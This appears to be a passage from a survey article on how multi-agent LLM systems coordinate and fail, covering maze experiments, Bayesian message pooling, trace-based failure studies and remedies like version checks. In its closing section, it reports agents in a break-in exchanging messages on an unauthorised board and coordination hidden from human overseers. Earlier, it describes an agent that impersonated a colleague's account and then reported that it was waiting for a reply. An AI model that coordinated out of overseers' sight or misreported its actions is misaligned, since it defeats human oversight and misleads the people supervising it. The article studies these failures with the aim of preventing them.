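In a dialogue from the 2026 conference version of Davidson and colleagues' paper, two copies of Grok 3 misunderstand each other's coordinates. The first agent writes them as (row, column) and the second as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. The first agent proposes moving right to (1,2), which is clear on its map. The second replies that its map has a wall at (1,2), meaning the square below the start. The first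 agent then accepts that (1,2) is a wall "even though it appears as a path on mine", and they agree to move down, into the wall the second agent reported.

The two maps hid different squares but never contradicted each other. If a square seemed clear on one and a wall on the other, either an agent had misread something or the two agents were using different names. The first agent had the evidence it needed but explained it away, as people do in the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown.

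Stronger models often prevent this in their first message. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinate system, giving the starting position, asking for the missing squares and proposing what to do next. GPT-4.1-mini explained the symbols but not how it would name positions, and although it could solve mazes alone, it did much worse in a pair. In a larger sample of dialogues, pairs that did more of this grounding also scored higher, even after adjusting for factors such as model family and route length. The grounding may not have caused the higher scores, because capable models may both ground their messages and reason better about mazes.

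### How Bayesian agents pool evidence

If two agents can't send everything they have seen, one option is to exchange probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* by Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) shows how this works with ideal reasoners who update by Bayes' rule. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between actions 0 and 1. Three facts matter, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. Both know that the probability that action 1 is right is

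p = 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

If b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, then p is 0.45, so action 0 is slightly better. The agents take turns sending either a probability or just the action they prefer.

| Speaker | Reasoning with probabilities | Probability sent | Action sent instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | b₁ adds 0.20, and the rest averages out because she doesn't know b₂ | 0.70 | 1 |
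| Bob | 0.70 tells him that b₁ is +1, so his own fact subtracts 0.15 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Alice | 0.55 tells her that b₂ is −1, so the last term subtracts 0.10 | 0.45 | 1 |

When the agents exchange probabilities, each message adds one fact, and the last message reflects all of the evidence. When they exchange only actions, Bob prefers action 1 whatever his fact is, so Alice learns nothing new from his message. Her estimate stays at 0.70, and they choose action 1. Over all the possible facts, agents who exchange only actions make the worse choice a quarter of the time.

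Alice can work out Bob's fact only because she knows how he turns evidence into a probability. She therefore needs only a small partner model, which covers his reasoning but not everything he has seen. The method also requires each combination of facts so far to give a different probability, because otherwise she couldn't tell which combination Bob meant.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their later probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those later probabilities must be equal. But agreement doesn't guarantee that they have pooled what they know. If the right action depended only on whether b₁ and b₂ matched, Alice and Bob would each announce a 0.5 probability of a match, agree at once and learn nothing from each other.

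The receiver must also be able to trust the numbers. An agent is calibrated if the actions it gives a probability of 70% turn out right 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues describe two common faults, overconfidence or underconfidence and being swayed by the partner's last report, with the formula

reported value = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5),

where p is the speaker's honest probability, q is the previous message, c scales confidence and λ measures the pull of the previous message. If c is 0.8 and λ is 1, Bob reports 0.74 instead of 0.55. Alice knows that his only honest answers are 0.55 and 0.85, and takes 0.74 for the nearer one, 0.85. She then reaches 0.95 for action 1, when the pooled evidence favours action 0.

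A receiver who knows c and λ can undo the error. More generally, Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from past conversations can recover the honest probability in this model, provided the correction uses both the current and previous messages.

### Where language models fall short

Shi and colleagues tried the same approach on split mazes. Small networks trained on the task solved more mazes over four rounds of exchanging probabilities, while those that exchanged actions didn't improve. But among ready-made language models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini did no better when asked to state probabilities in words than when they named an action, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better.

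The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct these reports, and tested it on 30 others. After four rounds, all four models succeeded at least twice as often as with uncorrected probabilities. The layout of the mazes weakens this as evidence for calibration. The route ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the next move was down or right 97% of the time. With GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for "up" or "left" with equal chances of "down" and "right" did about as well as the trained correction. With GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule. Most of the evidence that language models benefit from finer probabilities therefore rests on a small difference with one model.

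Giving agents more information didn't help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano received their partner's full response instead of a probability, their success rate was close to zero. Yet GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of mazes when it had the whole map. Like the coding agents in CooperBench, it had trouble using what a partner told it.

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that helps separate the loss of information from poor reasoning. In its 180 tasks, agents plan a menu or assign jobs. Each agent knows only some of the relevant facts, such as the ingredients in stock or one guest's preferences, and they talk for up to six rounds before deciding. The job assignments involve a leader and two workers, whereas most of the other experiments involve only pairs.

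The table shows scores for assigning jobs, as a percentage of the best possible result. The agents in the last column start with all the facts and still discuss the decision.

| Model | Each agent has some of the facts | One agent with all the facts | Several agents with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
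| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The difference between the first and last columns is what agents lose by having to get facts from each other. It ranges from 5 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 34 for DeepSeek. The difference between the last two columns is the gain from discussion, which is 21 points for GLM-4.7. Discussion gave the agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes, and for two models this more than made up for the missing facts. But the single agent decided in one pass, so it might have gained as much from reviewing its own work.

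Agents didn't always use reliable advice. In one condition, software calculated the best assignment from the facts the agents believed they had. GPT-5.1 agents would have scored 96.7 on average with its last suggestion, but they changed it every time and scored 76.1. The models might have done better with internal reasoning, which the researchers had turned off to make the comparison fair.

### Copies of one model and mixed pairs

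The household experiment gives some support to the idea that copies of a model can predict each other from what they would do themselves. When agents shared object knowledge but couldn't see each other's state, Gemini's lenient accuracy in predicting the partner's type of action rose from 38.0% to 49.4% for the robot and from 36.4% to 51.7% for the human. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that Gemini predicted its copy by imagining its own next step. Llama 70B improved by only 5 and 8 points.

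But even two copies of Llama 70B with identical, complete records of every object correctly predicted the type of action their partner would take next less than half the time. Their roles and histories differed, so what one copy would do may have been a poor guide to what the other would do. The copies of Grok 3 chose different orders for their coordinates, perhaps because the second was replying to a message and the first wasn't.

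Davidson and colleagues also paired different models. The result depended heavily on which model spoke first, and pairs from different families behaved differently from pairs within one family. This doesn't show whether similarity helps, because replacing one copy with a different model usually changes the pair's skill as well as how alike its members are. A fair test would compare pairs of copies with mixed pairs, in both speaking orders, using models that are equally capable alone and equally good at explaining themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues, for example, did not make this comparison, since they tested each model only with copies of itself.

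For now, the effect of speaking order can be put to use by having a stronger model conduct the opening turns and then hand over to a weaker, cheaper one. Davidson and colleagues call this relay inference. They tried handing over after two, four, six or eight turns and found that a strong start closed much of the gap. In those turns the agents settle how to name squares and describe moves, and the weaker model can then follow conventions it might not have thought to set up.

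## Failures and remedies in deployed multi-agent systems

Experimenters can isolate one cause of failure, but they decide in advance what can go wrong. Other researchers read traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did, to find failures that no one set up.

### Failures in seven agent frameworks

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces from seven popular software frameworks for building teams of agents, which worked on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks. With six expert annotators, they read about 150 traces without a fixed list of categories and grouped the problems into 14 kinds of failure. Several annotators then labelled the same traces separately, and the team revised its definitions until the labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Finally,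 they used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces with the finished list.

Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. In the October 2025 version of the study, 44.2% of the labelled failures were system design failures, such as agents repeating finished steps, 23.5% were failures to check results properly, and 32.3% were failures between agents.

| Failure between agents | Share of all labelled failures |
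|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent doesn't ask about something unclear | 6.8% |
| The conversation restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| An agent keeps back something its partner needs | 0.9% |

An earlier version, based on about 200 traces, put the total at 36.9%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes that figure.

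Only three of the six kinds of failure directly involve passing information between partners: failing to ask for it, ignoring it and withholding it. Together they make up just under 10% of the failures. The most common kind occurs within a single agent, but it also makes that agent hard to predict, because a partner who reads its reasoning will expect a different action from the one it takes.

In one trace, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the login name had to be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and didn't tell the supervisor, which had no reason to ask.

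The percentages show how early systems failed on tests. The models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which are well behind those of late 2026. The frameworks are widely used, but the tasks were mostly benchmark problems rather than customers' work.

### Newer studies of traces

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, asking where each error began and whether anything in the trace contradicted it. The runs came from two public collections, one of them released by Cemri and colleagues. Many of the traces are as old as those in Cemri and colleagues' work, although the method is newer.

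In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Only 11 of the 95 errors began in messages, handoffs or other coordination records, while 71 began in the goals, plans or evidence an agent was working from. So agents seem to have gone wrong mostly in their own work, and their partners then failed to correct them.

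A separate instance of Claude, a language model, labelled each trace. Each instance had the information that the run had failed, which makes contradictory evidence easier to spot than it is in the middle of a task. The 72% figure may therefore be an overestimate of how much the agents could reasonably have noticed.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It was wrong about who had received the message, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

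For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) produced new traces with open-weight models. Their agents debated the same question over several rounds instead of dividing up work. The researchers compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained an error of some kind. But the agents failed to correct an error in 94% of the failed debates, compared with 37% of the successful ones. Part of that difference is true by definition, since agents that end on the wrong answer haven't corrected their error.

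Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Teams made up of copies of one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more often failed to recover. Pitre and colleagues suggest that copies coordinate easily but share blind spots.

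### What two builders report

Anthropic and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, have both described their own systems. These are self-reports by companies that sell the products.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents, which search at the same time and report back. At first, the lead agent gave short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each interpreted the request reasonably but couldn't see how the others had interpreted it. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. More communication didn't always help, because early agents had also distracted each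 other with too many updates.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team made up of a lead agent and subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so some of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems because its parts depend on each other. The subagents couldn't coordinate with one another, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them while they worked.

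In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Walden Yan of Cognition argues against splitting work among agents at all. His example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like a different game, and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Sharing the earlier conversation with both helps them understand the task, but they may still choose clashing visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan argues that every action includes unstated decisions. He recommends using a single agent that does everything in order, with a second model to summarise its history when that gets too long.

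Both companies have since changed their systems. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now runs several agents on one task, but usually lets only one of them make changes while the others advise or review. Yan still sees little adoption of large groups of agents that all make changes in parallel. Cognition's Devin can also split a large job among copies of itself. Cognition found that managing agents wrongly assumed that the agents they had started shared their information, and that those agents did not pass on what they learned to the rest of the team by default. Yan attributes this to the agents' training, which had not required such communication.

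Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. It works best when it starts without any of Devin's context, which qualifies Yan's earlier advice to share as much context as possible. Yan thinks this is partly because the agent has to work out from the code alone what the code does, and so questions choices that Devin had accepted from the user. A shorter context also helps the model notice details. An agent that checks work may therefore do better without the common ground that agents need when they build on each other's work.

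In 2025, according to Yan, the subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code mostly answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. Claude Code's newer agent teams do work in parallel and exchange messages, though Anthropic still advises against having two agents edit the same file. The two companies' approaches are now fairly similar, since both run several agents at once and try to keep them from changing the same thing.

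### Which failures become public

Published traces and incidents are a selected sample. Researchers choose the frameworks and tasks, and companies decide what to disclose. Wang, Wen and colleagues read only failed runs. A designer can use this evidence to learn what kinds of failure to expect, but not how often a particular team will fail.

The sample probably also favours failures that are easy to notice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from production systems, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets, which show up on a bill. But if two agents agree on a wrong default value, the damage may appear much later, and people may not connect it with a misunderstanding.

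### Remedies that agents can follow

Each of six common remedies guards against a particular false belief.

| Remedy | False belief it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the plan before acting | My partner will leave this as it is | A message, and another whenever the plan changes |
| Acknowledge a message by restating it | My partner understood what I meant | A reply, and the sender's effort to compare it with the original |
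| Make commitments checkable | My partner has done what it promised | Writing and running the check |
| Keep a shared task record | Nobody is doing this, or somebody is | Reading the record and keeping it current |
| Claim a resource for a limited time | Nobody will change this while I work | Other agents wait, sometimes for one that has crashed |
| Check versions when writing | This is still as I read it | Repeated work after a rejection, which may be unnecessary |

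**Stating plans.** An agent's plan has to reach its partner before the partner acts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* compares three arrangements in nine scripted scenarios. One scenario succeeded without coordination, four succeeded when software warned agents about clashing edits, and all nine succeeded when a planner scheduled the edits in advance. The planner also cut merge conflicts from 13 to none, while the warnings only cut them to 12. Warnings worked when one agent was waiting for another's finished code, but they came after the edit when both agents were editing at once.

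Unlike scripted agents, real agents sometimes don't do what the plan requires. CooperBench provides some evidence from real agents, but it shows only that early plans correlate with fewer merge conflicts.

**Restating messages.** A useful acknowledgement, like a report-back between people, restates the request in the recipient's own words and adds what the recipient will assume, for example "I'll add the case_sensitive option, with True as its default". A partner who wanted False can then object. In CooperBench's Jinja2 task, however, the partner didn't react to this mistake. A rule for acknowledgements should therefore also require the requester to compare the restatement with what it meant, and to confirm or correct it.

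Such a rule also makes silence informative, so the agent that waited for Alex Turner could have concluded after a few minutes that its message hadn't arrived. CooperBench doesn't isolate the effect of restated acknowledgements. The closest evidence is that maze-solving pairs who did more grounding scored higher, which is only a correlation.

**Checkable commitments.** Suppose agent A promises B a function called edit_files that accepts a list of filenames. A can send B the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs, and a test that calls the function with two files. B then writes code to fit that line and runs the test before relying on the function. If B can run A's code, this addresses the broken commitments behind about a third of the CooperBench failures that Khatua and colleagues read.

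A test can also give false assurance, since A will test only what A has thought of. ParallACT's agents often passed their own tests and still failed as a pair, so the test has to run both agents' code together. Reconciling the agents' changes after they finish helps little. Mediratta and colleagues had another model do this for pairs that could exchange messages. With Claude Opus 4.8, this raised success on contradictory tasks from 14% with an ordinary Git merge to 20%.

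A **shared task record** lists each piece of work, who has it, its status and when it was last updated. It could have prevented the duplicated research on supply chains if the entries had been as specific as "car chips, 2021". The time of the last update matters because an entry marked "in progress" may belong to an agent that crashed an hour ago.

Reading the shared record uses up an agent's context. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that every framework it examined sends the complete updated document to each agent that might need it. Sending only the changes uses less context, but an agent that missed an earlier change will misread later ones.

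*AgentRoom* (2026) tests a record combined with claims on files. Agents claim a file before editing it, post their status and share a log. The main set of runs had no semantic conflicts (changes that merge cleanly but don't work together). The paper also compares the system with parallel agents that use the same amount of computing and merge their work at the end, and it attributes the improvement to the explicit signals. This is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show how much the record contributes by itself.

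**Time-limited claims.** An agent claims a file for a set time, such as ten minutes, and the others stay out until it releases the file or the time runs out. The limit frees the file if the agent crashes. The software also has to reject a late write from an agent that wrongly believes it still holds the file.

Claude Code's agent teams and editors from Cursor and JetBrains already use claims on files, according to *AgentRoom*. Some claims are only advisory. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes grite, a tool that records how coding agents coordinate, and acknowledges that grite's claims can't bind an agent that ignores them. Its developers hadn't yet measured how often agents comply. When Liu, Chen and colleagues relied on instructions to keep agents out of each other's way in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), the agents often broke the instructions and silently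 overwrote each other's work. *Claim Plane* (2026) reports that stricter claims, which software must accept before an agent can write, improved reliability in a test of 360 runs on 30 pairs of features.

### Two agents and one record

A version check numbers each record, raises the number with every change, tracks which version each agent read, and accepts an agent's write only if that version is still current. *S-Bus* (2026) points out that web servers have been able to do this for single pages since 1999.

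Suppose that two agents maintain the settings of a payment service. The timeout, the time to wait for a bank's answer, is 30 seconds. After a failure, the service tries again up to two times. Customers must never wait longer than 120 seconds, so

timeout × (retries + 1) ≤ 120.

The longest wait is currently 30 × 3 = 90 seconds. Agent A is dealing with a slow bank and wants a 40-second timeout. Agent B is dealing with dropped connections and wants three retries.

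| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads version 17 | Reads version 17 | Version 17: 30 seconds, 2 retries |
| 2 | Calculates 40 × 3 = 120, which is allowed | Calculates 30 × 4 = 120, which is allowed | Version 17 |
| 3 | Sets the timeout to 40, based on version 17; the software accepts | Is still writing its command | Version 18: 40 seconds, 2 retries |
| 4 | | Sets the retries to 3, based on version 17; the software refuses and returns version 18 | Version 18 |
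| 5 | | Calculates 40 × 4 = 160, which is too long | Version 18 |
| 6 | | Keeps 2 retries and asks A whether a shorter timeout would do | Version 18 |

Without the check, the record would have had a 40-second timeout and three retries, and customers could have waited 160 seconds. If B had written back the whole record from its context, it would have reset the timeout to 30 seconds and undone A's work without either agent noticing.

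The software has to compare the versions and make the change in one indivisible step. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested doing these as separate steps, using a database and 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting access. They timed a competing change to fall between the check and the write. Unsafe writes still went through in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check.

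The version check corrects B's stale belief about the timeout but doesn't show B why A changed it. B could then submit an edit, based on version 18, that sets the timeout back to 30 and the retries to 3. The software would accept the edit, and the slow bank would cause failures again. ParallACT's agents overwrote each other in a similar way when they saw a partner's edits without knowing the request behind them.

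### What version checks cost and miss

Liu, Chen and colleagues built version checks into STORM, a system that controls how coding agents read and write shared files. STORM accepts an agent's write only if none of the files the agent has read have changed since it read them. If STORM rejects the write, it sends the agent the current file, the differences and a list of other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work. Agents leave comments in the code to explain what each part is for.

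The researchers tested STORM on 16 software projects. The scores are the average percentage of tests passed per project.

| Model | One agent | Team with separate copies | Team with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

STORM clearly beat separate copies with all three models, but it beat a single agent only with Claude. Pooling all tests, which gives large projects more weight, put STORM ahead of single agents with every model. Claude agents given only instructions to keep them apart scored 65.4, so the software made a real difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the version checks from that of the comments.

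The check took about a tenth of a millisecond in database tests by Zheng and colleagues. The greater burden is the reasoning an agent must repeat after a rejection. If an agent reads 20 files that each change about once every 100 minutes and then reasons for five minutes, the formula for stale reports gives a 63% chance of rejection. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) therefore recommends locking a contested item in advance when wasting the reasoning would be worse than keeping other agents out.

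Many rejections are also unnecessary. In scripted tests by Zheng and colleagues, the version check blocked 80% of the writes that a rival change had left harmless. That figure depends on which changes the researchers scripted, so it doesn't predict how often the check would block real agents. The alternative is to check the condition that matters, so the payment software could accept any change that keeps the longest wait within 120 seconds, whatever the version. In the tests, such checks blocked none of the harmless writes and, like the version check, allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions the researchers had declared. But all five hazards the researchers had left out of those conditions got through.

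The software should also keep track of the version number itself. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The models, all small, sometimes wrote a number they hadn't been shown. If B had read version 17 but put 18 in its request, its change would have passed.

Version checks also miss reads that the software doesn't detect and decisions that don't end in a write. S-Bus uses agents' web requests to infer what they have read, but Lyu and colleagues note that 74% of the reads in its coding tests didn't appear in those requests. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* describes a test in which one agent read an old version of a support ticket and passed the case on without writing anything. The software had nothing to check, so the stale information went to the next agent. This happened in 3% of sessions.

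In the Kubernetes case, a version check on the geo service alone would not have stopped either agent, because B copied geo before A changed it and the copying didn't change geo. A check on everything the agents had read might have worked, because A had listed the services before B's copy existed. Software that versioned this list would have stopped A's repair and shown A the new copy. A would still have had to realise that the copy mattered, and it failed to do so at its closing check.

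### Common ground that excludes the overseers

These remedies help agents predict each other but may leave out the people who supervise them. Agents with plenty of common ground can agree on a plan and carry it out before anyone else knows about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Better coordination makes matters worse when agents are doing something their overseers wouldn't allow.

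Ordinary coordination can be hidden too. *Before the Pull Request* argues that people who study only the changes agents submit can't see how the agents arrived at them. At Cognition, Devin and its review agent resolve most bugs between themselves before a person looks at the code. This saves the person time, but the person may not learn which parts were difficult.

Overseers can also form false beliefs about what the agents did. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reader would reasonably have assumed that the agents had worked out that answer.

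Designers can reduce the problem by sending plans, claims and rejected writes through a record that people can read and agents can't alter. Nobody could read all of it, so the software should draw attention to the entries that matter, such as an ignored claim or two agents repeatedly undoing each other's changes. The agents should also have no other way to communicate. If they can leave messages in a file or on an outside website, the record will contain only the coordination they chose to put there.
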